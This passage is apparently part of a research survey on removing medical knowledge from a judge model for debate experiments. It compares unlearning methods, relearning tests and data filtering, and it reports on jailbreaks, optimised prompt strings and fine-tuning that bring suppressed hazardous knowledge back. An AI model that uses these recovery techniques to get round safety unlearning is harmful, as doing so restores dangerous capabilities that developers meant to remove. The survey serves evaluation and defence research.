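Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read something from them, such as whether a statement is true. To test a judge, an experimenter would record its activations on true and false medical statements, train the probe on some of the facts and test it on others. Slocum and colleagues used probes to compare ways of implanting false claims. When they only told a model in its prompt to believe a claim, its activations still differed from those for beliefs it really held.

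Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different measure. They translated a small model's intermediate activations into words and counted how often terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These terms appeared much more often when the original model worked with a false claim than after the researchers trained it to accept claims supplied in a special part of the prompt. A measure like this could help distinguish a judge that only acts as if it accepts a claim from one that has no view on it.

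If a probe recovers the right answers from a model, and the same procedure recovers nothing from a model known to be ignorant, then the first model holds relevant information. A failed probe is only weak evidence of ignorance, because a probe measures only what the model computes while reading a particular text, and a fact can be stored in the weights without being used in that computation. Deeb and Roger note that probes fail on models treated with one common unlearning method, even though the right prompts still elicit the knowledge.

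### Cue tests

A cue test supplies text from the target domain but leaves out the answer. Calderon and colleagues gave models a passage of about 100 words that stopped just before the answer, and asked for eight completions. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the gradable completions were right. They turned off step-by-step reasoning so that the models could not work out the answer.

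This test matters more for a judge than for most other models because a debate transcript is a long cue that can bring back answers the question alone did not.

Scores on direct questions poorly predict how a model will score when it is given related material or jailbroken. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya applied several unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B. Two of the resulting models scored nearly the same on direct biology questions, 25.0% and 26.1%. The researchers then added passages and solved questions from the domain, and also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The first model's highest score under any of these was 28.1%, while the second's was 60.1%. But the first model's accuracy on 100 harmless questions from neighbouring parts of biology had fallen from 100% to 26%, so it would make a poor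 judge of anything biological.

If a cue raises the judge's score, the fact was either stored in the judge or inferable from the text. To tell which, the experimenter can give the same text to laypeople or to a model that never saw the domain. If they improve as much as the judge does, the answer can be inferred from the text. If the cue doesn't change the score, that is good evidence that ordinary domain language won't bring back the knowledge, though only for cues like those tested.

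### Brief fine-tuning on related facts

The strongest of these tests changes the model's weights. Deeb and Roger start with facts that a model is supposed to have lost, chosen so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. They randomly split these facts into a training set, *T*, and a test set, *V*, then fine-tune the model on *T* and ask it about *V*. In their experiments, *T* held 628 questions and *V* held 157.

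If the facts in *T* and *V* are independent, training on *T* cannot teach the answers in *V*, but it can undo a general habit of withholding them. A large rise in the score on *V* therefore shows that the facts were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger found such a rise with the unlearning methods they tried on knowledge from pretraining. To check that the facts were independent, they made up names and birth years and ran the procedure on a model that had never seen them. The model's best score on *V* was 31.2%, which they took as confirmation that *T* revealed little about *V*.

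If accuracy on *V* stays low, the facts may be gone. They may also be hidden separately in different parts of the network, so that recovering some does not recover the others, or the experimenter may have trained on the wrong kind of text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that recovery depended on whether the training sentences were grammatically similar to the forgotten text. Similar sentences restored nearly everything within about 24 steps, while sentences that resembled the test questions had a much weaker effect.

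Another approach is to teach the model the missing facts again and measure how quickly it learns them. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), a model relearned facts faster than it learned matched facts it had never seen. The experiment also included facts for which the model had first learned a wrong answer, to check whether practice with the question alone could explain the difference. Without matched facts, relearning speed means little, because nobody knows how fast a truly ignorant model would learn the same material.

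### When the test supplies the knowledge

The stronger tests also have a weakness, because they give the model something it didn't have before. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this makes many published results hard to interpret, whether they suggest that unlearning worked or that it failed.

In their clearest example, they wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 fictional authors from TOFU, a standard data set for unlearning research. They tested Phi-1.5, which came out before the data set existed and so could not have known any of the answers. After they fine-tuned it on up to 500 of the questions, its accuracy on the others rose significantly. The fictional authors evidently had enough in common for the model to pick up patterns. An experimenter who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would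 wrongly conclude that the model still had the knowledge.

Prompts can add information too. One common attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes a model answer correctly. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry roughly 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that encoding the answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could hold them. This is only a possibility, because the attack used fewer than ten questions to find its string. To test it, they trained a model on the test answers, used that model to find a string from seven questions, and gave the string to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

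The scoring method also matters. With an optimised string of this kind, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues scored the option letter to which it gave the highest probability, but only 26.3% when they scored its written answer. Someone who checked only the written answers could conclude that the model had lost the knowledge, even though the letter probabilities suggest it survived.

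Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and report how much information a test adds, and that they test the model in the formats people will use it in. For a judge, that format is a transcript followed by a choice between two answers. They also suggest tests of memorisation, such as finding the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce a given text. A very short prompt is strong evidence that the text is stored, but failure to find one is inconclusive.

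Their objection weakens the evidence from any single score, but comparison with a control model addresses much of it. If a model that never had the knowledge goes through the same fine-tuning or reads the same prompt, its improvement shows how much a model can learn from the test itself. Such a control is expensive to train for a subject like medicine. If the test covers invented facts, or events after an existing model's training data ended, that model can serve as the control.

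### How many questions the test needs

Even a perfectly ignorant judge will rarely score exactly 50%, because some of its guesses are lucky. For a true accuracy *p* and *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Solving for *n*, with *p* = 0.5 and a margin of 3 percentage points, gives

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 1,067

or about 1,070 two-choice questions. A judge that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores 50% + *k*/2, so each point of error in the score corresponds to two points of knowledge. The last column below shows how much a judge could know if it scored exactly 50% and its true accuracy lay at the top of the margin.

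| Two-choice questions | Margin of error | Answers the judge could still know |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 20% |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | 14% |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 9% |
| 1,070 | ±3.0 points | 6% |
| 3,842 | ±1.6 points | 3% |

A score on 100 questions that doesn't differ significantly from chance is therefore weak evidence of ignorance. At 6%, the distortion is tolerable, because the 30-point benefit in the earlier example would appear as 27.6 points even if the judge lost a tenth of the answers it knew.

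The margin accounts only for luck in guessing, not for knowledge that the questions fail to bring out. Several questions about the same fact count for less than the same number about different facts, and one question asked in both answer orders does not count as two. Four-choice questions are more efficient because guessing succeeds less often. About 800 of them give the same 3-point margin around 25%, which corresponds to knowing 4% of the answers.

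## Unlearning a domain after training

Unlearning can start from any finished model whose weights are available. It requires two collections of text, one covering the target domain, such as medical papers, and one representing the knowledge to keep, such as general web pages. Unlearning changes the weights so that the model gets worse on the target text but stays as good as before on everything else.

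Training works by reducing a number called the loss. A language model's usual loss on a text is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The better the model predicts a text, the lower its loss. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, describe a broad class of unlearning methods as minimising a weighted sum of two losses:

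*L* = *L*(target) + *λ* × *L*(retained)

The number *λ* sets how strongly training protects the retained knowledge. The methods differ mainly in what they do to the target text.

### Methods that change the model's answers

Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the target domain and continues it on retained text:

*L* = −(loss on target text) + *λ* × (loss on retained text)

Suppose a model completes the sentence "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of" with "bleeding" at a probability of 0.9. Its loss on that token is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. Because the target loss has a minus sign, training increases this loss by making "bleeding" less likely. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Each further tenfold cut in probability adds 2.3, without limit, so training can keep distorting the model long after it has stopped giving the answer. The retained-text term limits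 this distortion. A common variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is more stable because it lowers the probability of the target text relative to the probability under a reference model.

Gradient difference can alter weights anywhere in the network, but its loss depends only on the final probabilities. A small change anywhere between the stored fact and the answer can produce a low loss, so the loss doesn't specifically favor erasing the fact itself.

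Training on random wrong answers uses the ordinary loss on false text. Deeb and Roger took multiple-choice questions and wrote a plain statement for each wrong option. For example, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, so the model trained on statements that he became king in 1971, 1973 and 1978. Because these statements contradict one another, the model should not settle on any of the false years.

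This method adds new associations that compete with the old one, but the old one may remain in the model. If the model spreads its belief evenly over three wrong years and avoids the right one, it still reveals the answer by elimination. Most debate experiments offer only two answers, so there is only one wrong answer to train on, and the judge would acquire a false belief instead of becoming ignorant.

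### Methods that change the model's activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on the activations inside the model. The team that built the WMDP questions introduced it in 2024. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives its loss as

*L* = average of ‖*h*(target text) − *c***u**‖² + *λ* × average of ‖*h*(retained text) − *h*₀(retained text)‖²

Here *h* is the list of activations at one chosen layer of the model in training, and *h*₀ is the same list in the original model. **u** is a random direction fixed at the start, and *c* sets how far along it the activations should go. Training pushes the activations for every medical text towards the same meaningless point and keeps the activations for other text where they were. The later layers then receive little information about what a medical text says. Facts stored in those layers can remain there, but the layers no longer receive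 the input that would normally retrieve them.

Circuit breaking also disrupts activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed it to interrupt a model as it begins to write something harmful. It needs no random target. On target text, it minimises

max(0, cos(*h*₀, *h*))

The cosine is 1 when the new activations point in the same direction as the original ones and 0 when the two are perpendicular. Training turns the activations until they are perpendicular to the original ones and no further. On retained text, it minimises the distance between *h* and *h*₀. At step *t* of *T*, the target term has a weight proportional to 1 − *t*/2*T* and the retained term a weight proportional to *t*/2*T*, so training starts with only the target term and ends with the two weighted equally.

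Circuit breaking puts its changes into low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the existing weights. The original weights stay frozen and still contain everything the model has learned. Before any further training, the method cut the average success rate of a range of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the model's average on standard benchmarks fell only from 68.8 to 68.3.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

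A judge that has lost medicine still needs biology, but RMU has trouble separating the two. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, show why by splitting its target loss into two parts:

average distance² to *c***u** = (distance of the mean activation to *c***u**)² + spread of the activations around their mean

The loss reaches zero only when every target text produces exactly the same activations. Suppose a model is meant to forget that an invented author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. If both facts lead to the same activations, the later layers have to give the same answer for both parents.

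To measure how much unlearning damages related knowledge, Shkabrii and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B about 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. They then tried to remove the occupations of 256 people and keep their majors. RMU brought accuracy on the occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, but accuracy on the same people's majors fell from 99% to 19%. Tuning RMU across different layers and settings did not eliminate this loss.

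Their own method, PINT, kept the majors at 97%. It allows activations for different target texts to differ, provided they reveal nothing about the next token. It measures this with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is zero when the activations and the next tokens are statistically independent. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that

EM − EM₀ ≤ *C* × √HSIC

where EM is the share of target tokens the model predicts correctly, EM₀ is the share it would get right by guessing common words, and *C* depends on how abruptly the predictions change between similar activations. On one set of invented biographies, EM₀ is only about 1%. When HSIC reaches zero, the model can do no better than that.

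PINT also worked on a much larger model, Llama-3-70B. Accuracy on WMDP's four-choice computer-security questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, while the general-knowledge score fell by only 0.2 points. However, the bound applies only to the weights at the time of measurement and doesn't limit what later training might bring back. Shkabrii and colleagues also caution that passing current benchmarks doesn't prove that the information can never be recovered.

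In a comparison of 12 unlearning methods, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found a similar problem with RMU. They measured how sensitive the loss on a text is to each weight and how far unlearning changed that sensitivity. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. These are their results for RMU on Llama-3.1-8B:

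| Text | Change in sensitivity to the weights | Perplexity compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Target domain | 7.05% | about 10,000 times higher |
| Neighbouring material to be kept | 6.04% | about 100 times higher |
| General text from Wikipedia | 0.24% | unchanged |

An experimenter who checked only general text would conclude that RMU had done no harm. On the same model, three other methods changed the sensitivity on target text by less than 0.1%. Ataee and Triantafillou found that methods with similar forgetting scores could differ greatly in what they changed inside the model. They add that a large change is evidence that unlearning altered the model, but not proof that it removed the knowledge.

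### Do the facts leave the weights?

Deeb and Roger tested this directly, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They applied gradient difference, RMU and wrong-answer training to three collections of facts that the model had learned in pretraining: the years of major 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Knowing some of the facts in a collection is little help in guessing the others.

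Each collection had five parts of 157 facts each. Four parts formed the training set *T* and the fifth formed the test set *V*. Deeb and Roger first unlearned *T* and *V* together, using plain statements of the facts. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5% of its original level. They then retrained the model on *T* alone, using multiple-choice questions, for up to six passes through the data at several learning rates, and tested it on *V*. They did this with two choices of *V* and averaged the results.

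The original model went through the same retraining, which gave them a fair comparison:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on *V* after retraining)

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates the share of knowledge recovered. If the original model scored 80% on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model would have recovered about 83% of the original accuracy.

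Since the facts are independent, the answers must have come from the model's weights, so unlearning had not met the mutual-information criterion. Most likely, unlearning had only trained the model to suppress this kind of knowledge, and training on *T* reversed this.

Deeb and Roger checked this explanation by teaching a model invented birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers frozen. Training continued until the model got 98% right. They then froze the first half and applied gradient difference only to the second. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays the model was meant to forget and was 82% on other people's. By a normal test, this would count as fairly selective unlearning, although the first half, which had learned the birthdays, was unchanged. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%.

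On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of the target knowledge. Retraining often recovered it even when they dropped the loss term for retained text. The need to protect other knowledge therefore can't be the main reason these methods fail to remove the facts.

The exception was a test in which Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied the usual unlearning methods. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and wrong-answer training, but remained high for RMU. An earlier version of the study found recovery in this test too, because some names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially than pretraining and is easier to undo. Many unlearning studies test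 on facts about invented authors, which the model first learned by fine-tuning, so their results may overstate how well the same methods would remove medical knowledge learned in pretraining.

The test is also of limited use in medicine because it needs independent facts, such as the years in which regulators approved different drugs. Explanations of how drugs work don't qualify, because learning some of them helps a model infer the rest.

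### What later studies add

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered some forgotten facts without retraining the model, by adding a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to its activations. The researchers derived the vector from the way unlearning shifts activations. To avoid putting the forgotten facts back in, they used biographies of other authors, whom the model was meant to remember. The recovered details were therefore probably still in the weights. A random vector restored much less, and the effect was stronger in Gemma models than in Qwen models. The researchers conclude that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal.

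Even when unlearning removes a fact rather than suppressing it, a model can infer the fact from related ones. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes a method that searches for chains of facts that lead to the target and unlearns the smallest set of facts that breaks every chain. To make a model forget that combining warfarin and ibuprofen is dangerous, for example, the method might also have to remove what each drug does to clotting. Unlearning all of medicine removes many of these chains anyway, but some may depend on biology that the judge is supposed to keep.

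Other studies retrain the model on the forgotten material and measure how quickly it relearns it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) ran this test on facts about invented authors. Models quickly relearned the facts when the unlearning method was gradient ascent (gradient difference without the retained-text term), NPO or training to reply "I don't know". Models unlearned with the paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as a model retrained without those facts.

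The comparison with a retrained model is essential, because training on material from the target domain can teach a model facts it never had. Li and colleagues applied unlearning methods to a small model that had never seen a group of invented authors, then trained it on facts about those authors. This training raised a score for how much of the text the model could reproduce from 0.032 to 0.257 after RMU and from 0.112 to 0.326 after NPO, although the model had no old knowledge to recover. They propose to prevent such learning by pushing certain units in the network into a range where almost no training signal passes through them. That makes it harder for a model to learn a subject later, which is different from not knowing it now.

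The same caution applies to the closest existing parallel to an ignorant judge. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) used unlearning to make a model behave like a beginner that could then be taught. The model improved with further teaching, especially when a second model coached it, but it did not return to its original level. The gap was widest when the researchers had unlearned 30–50% of the material. They interpret the improvement as the return of suppressed knowledge. Some of it may be, but a real beginner would also improve with a coach, so the result doesn't show how much knowledge the model had kept after unlearning.

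### Training an unlearned model to judge

Further training can undo unlearning, even when the training examples have nothing to do with the target domain. This is a problem for experimenters who may want to train the judge after unlearning to make it better at judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suspected that current models get little practice at this, and an obvious remedy would be to train the judge on a few thousand example debates with correct verdicts.

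O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking to suppress a 6.9-billion-parameter model's knowledge of the WMDP biology questions, then fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. The suppression quickly stopped working. It also failed when they used a version of circuit breaking that trains the model to withstand deliberate disturbances to its activations.

The knowledge that returned after circuit breaking must have been in the model all along, rather than learned from the Wikipedia articles, which cover some biology. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the target material out of other models' data before pretraining, then gave those models the same training. The filtered models' scores did not change over roughly 12,000 training steps.

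Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, found the same with tasks closer to judging. They used RMU and NPO to make models unlearn the biology questions, then trained the models either to solve grade-school mathematics problems or to sort news articles by topic. Both methods lost their effect as the models got better at the new task. RMU suppressed the knowledge more strongly at first but wore off faster.

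The form of the training examples also matters, because sentences built like the forgotten ones restore them most easily. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that questions worded like the forgotten ones but about other authors brought back the names a model had forgotten, while further facts about the forgotten authors sometimes restored nothing. In a separate experiment with Harry Potter trivia, "lorem ipsum" placeholder text restored about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter. Judging examples are very uniform, since each contains a question, two answers, a transcript and a verdict. If the experimenter also used two-choice questions for the unlearning, judge training would resemble the forgotten material in form even if it covered only law or history.

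In that study, paraphrasing the target questions into many different sentence structures before unlearning them greatly reduced the later recovery and did less damage to the rest of the model.

Wang and colleagues instead add a penalty to the unlearning loss:

*λ*₂ × ‖∇*w* *ℓ*(*w* · model; *D*)‖², evaluated at *w* = 1

Here *ℓ* is the loss on some unrelated task *D*, such as mathematics, and *w* is a hypothetical factor that scales the model's predictions. The penalty is large if a small change in *w* would change the loss. Training with the penalty therefore pushes the weights toward a stationary point of the loss on *D*, so that later fine-tuning is less likely to move them. Using one unrelated task in the penalty was enough to give some protection against fine-tuning on others. Across six kinds of fine-tuning, the penalty improved RMU's robustness by 23% on average.

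The most encouraging result comes from *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026). In tests on three models with three to nine billion parameters, its method, JensUn++, kept the forgotten knowledge from resurfacing after further training on the retained material. This is a milder test than Deeb and Roger's, which retrains the model on part of the target domain, but it is closer to what a judge would go through.

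The simplest precaution is to train the model as a judge before unlearning the domain. The experimenter then has to check that unlearning hasn't harmed its judging. If judge training has to come after unlearning, the experimenter needs to repeat the closed-book and cue tests when it ends, because the earlier results apply only to the model before that training.

### Copying the behaviour into damaged weights

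All these methods modify the weights that hold the knowledge, and their success is measured mainly by how the model behaves. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether even perfect behaviour would show that the knowledge was gone. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, the domain to be unlearned, and another model of the same design on the English alone.

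They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages, a procedure known as distillation. The loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the probability that the teacher gives to a possible next token and *q* is the student's probability for the same token. The sum is zero when the two agree on every token, and training brought it close to zero. A third model, starting from random weights, learned to imitate the same teacher.

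All three models now behaved almost identically, as if none of them had learned Korean. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each on Korean text for 500 steps. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, while the model that started from random weights learned at about the same speed as its teacher. The bilingual model must have kept something in its weights that its outputs no longer showed.

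In practice, nobody has a teacher model that never saw the target domain. Lee and colleagues therefore used teachers that they had trained to unlearn the domain with gradient difference, RMU or maximum-entropy training, which pushes the model towards giving every token equal probability on target text. They distilled each teacher into a randomly initialised network. The students relearned the domain much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

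The result depends on how well the teacher loses the target knowledge while keeping the rest. A second set of experiments aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After maximum-entropy training, the teacher correctly answered 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. After RMU, it scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

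Distilling into random weights means training a whole model again. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost by damaging the unlearned model only partly. Their method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), has three steps. It first unlearns the target domain by one of the usual methods. It then makes a copy of the unlearned model and damages the copy's weights:

*θ*(damaged) = (1 − *α*) × *θ*(unlearned) + *α* × *β* × *N*

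Here *θ* is the network's weights and *N* is random noise of the kind normally used to initialise a new network. With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives noise at 6% of the normal starting scale. With both at 1, noise replaces the old weights entirely. Finally, UNDO trains the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged unlearned model. In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, training stopped when the copy reached 95% of that model's performance on retained knowledge or had gone through the pretraining data once.

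More damage destroys more of the residual knowledge, but the repair takes longer. Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale from 0, for ordinary unlearning, to 1, for a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the compute spent, and even *α* = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. Arithmetic needed an *α* of at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. The amount of noise mattered much less than *α*, and shrinking the weights alone could also work.

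At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires labeling every document. This may be the larger saving for a subject like medicine, which appears in news stories, novels and recipes as well as in journals.

The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, with *α* = 0.25 and no noise, to remove the knowledge needed to answer the WMDP questions. UNDO slowed relearning, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced robustness and general knowledge about as well. They think they repaired the model too little, since they distilled it on text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. A developer with the full data and more compute might do better.

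UNDO is attractive for a judge mainly because it should leave less of the target domain for later training to bring back. But the student copies the teacher's predictions on all text, including medical text, so if the teacher can no longer make sense of a medical passage, the student probably won't be able to either. The best teacher would fail medical questions asked on their own but still predict the next word of a medical passage from what the passage has already explained.

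## Pretraining without the domain

Data filtering, unlike unlearning, removes medical text before the model is trained. The experimenter trains a model from random weights on the remaining text, so it learns little about medicine. This requires a full pretraining run. A person or program also has to decide which parts of hundreds of billions of words are medical. Any medical text they miss can teach the model some medicine, and any other text they remove by mistake can leave unnecessary gaps in its knowledge.

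### Deleting whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues deleted every document that seemed to cover the biology behind the WMDP questions. They gave a language model 15,231 papers on the subject and had it list scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The model then checked whether each term was relevant by itself, and the researchers dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "viral assembly".

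The filter looks for documents with at least two of these terms. About 92% of web documents have fewer and stay in the training data. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, can then estimate how likely each document in the remaining 8% is to belong to the domain. The researchers set the threshold at about 1%, so a document stays only if its estimated probability is below that.

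Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and example questions. The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes every document the keyword list flags, which was 8.4% of documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter does the same in the first phase but uses the classifier in the second, where it deleted 5.0%. The filtered models trained on a little of their text twice so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

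| Filter in the first phase | Filter in the second phase | Multiple choice | Completion | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing gives 25% on both biology tests. On the completion test, all three filtered models scored within the margin of error of chance (about 2.6 points for 1,076 questions). But the unfiltered model scored only 36.3%, so filtering could remove only about 11 points. O'Brien and colleagues chose to stop at a fairly weak model to leave computing time for the filtering experiments. A judge that started with good knowledge of the subject would be a harder test.

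The multiple-choice results are less impressive, because the strong filter removed only 7.6 of the unfiltered model's 18 points above chance. Some of the remaining 10 points probably come from clues in the answer options. The researchers excluded 405 questions as guessable, and the strongly filtered model scored 49% on those. But they kept questions that only one or two of the three screening models could guess, so the wording may still have helped. Testing the model on the answer options alone would show how much.

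The average score on four general benchmarks fell by half a point with the strong filter and rose by almost two points with the weak one. Nearly all of that rise came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model. The scores showed no sign of serious damage from either filter.

### Teaching the subject back

O’Brien and colleagues next tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 papers of the WMDP collection for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining, such as circuit breaking.

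The WMDP questions came from these papers, so even a completely ignorant model should improve after training on them. Deeb and Roger instead retrained their models on facts that reveal nothing about the test questions. In this test, only the speed of improvement can indicate residual knowledge, and the slow improvement suggests that the filtered models had little to recover.

The gap in relearning speed may not be due solely to missing information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rescaling some of a model's weights, with no training or data, can change which of these models relearns faster.

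A newer study, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), appears to contradict the result. Glarou and Jaggi trained models of up to a billion parameters after removing the documents with the most medical content, a fifth of the text. They then fine-tuned these models on medical papers until the models predicted other medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, roughly the length of a novel and about 0.0005% of its pretraining data.

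Papers totaling the length of a novel can't contain all the medical knowledge the filter removed. More likely, the model quickly learned how medical papers are written, which makes their next words easier to predict. The unfiltered model had learned mainly from educational web pages, so it was probably not especially good at predicting research papers. Loss on medical text and accuracy on medical questions can therefore change quite differently, and accuracy matters more for a judge.

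### Removing only the medical words

One page in Rathi and Radford's data describes a hydroponic farm and mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole page. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, which would let the model learn from the text about the farm but not from the words about infection.

Labelling tokens is difficult because a word such as "virus" may refer to an illness or a computer program. The researchers began with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They had other language models describe features from Gemma 2 9B and decide which were medical, which gave them 600.

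A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it at least four standard deviations above the mean. A token next to a medical one then counts as medical too if it activates even one of the features, and this repeats until no more tokens change. In "insert the catheter", the label can spread from "catheter" to the whole phrase.

Running this procedure on all the pretraining text would be far too expensive, so Rathi and Radford used labels from a sample to train a cheaper classifier on 8.2 million tokens. It combines a model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. On web pages it had an F1 score of 0.894. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tokens that are medical, with recall, the share of medical tokens that the classifier flags:

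F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were both 0.894, the classifier would find 894 of every 1,000 medical tokens and wrongly flag 106 non-medical ones. These counts treat the autoencoder's labels as correct, some of which are wrong.

Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. Removal masks the loss too, but also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Suppose the classifier flags only "warfarin" in the sentence "My grandmother takes warfarin, so she bruises easily". With loss masking, the model still reads "warfarin" while learning to predict "bruises", so it can learn that the two go together. With removal, it learns only that someone who takes something bruises easily. The disadvantage of removal is that the surrounding text makes less sense.

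### How much token filtering removes

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To compare the filters, they worked out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as each filtered model did. For the largest model, this was less than one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train it with token removal, and about one thirtieth with document filtering.

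The models' predictions differ less than these ratios suggest, because loss falls slowly as computing increases. If every tenfold increase in computing cut the loss by 11%, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 19% higher. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, so filtering worked better on larger models in this range.

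After further training on multiple-choice questions, the 1.8-billion-parameter models with document or token filtering scored near chance on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and on MedQA, which comes from the American licensing exam. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on MedQA and the medical parts of MMLU. Token filtering also slightly lowered biology scores, but had no effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

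The ignorance also seems to extend to the models' internal representations. Rathi and Radford trained probes on the activations of their smallest models. Probes on token-filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text about as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. This suggests that the filtered models represent medicine as one unfamiliar subject with little internal structure.

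They also compared filtering with RMU by fine-tuning each 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many. The RMU model started with a far higher loss, but most of that difference disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

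Glarou and Jaggi repeated much of this comparison and found a smaller advantage for token filtering. These are their results for the one-billion-parameter models. The middle columns give the rise in loss on correct answers compared with an unfiltered model.

| Method | Medical answers | Biology answers | Tokens of medical papers needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
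| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Token filtering needed 2.2 times as many tokens as document filtering, whereas the figures from Rathi and Radford imply a ratio of almost nine. Their models were larger, which may explain part of the difference. Token filtering also raised the loss on medical answers about 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, but it increased the damage to biology by almost the same factor, so on this measure it was not much more selective.

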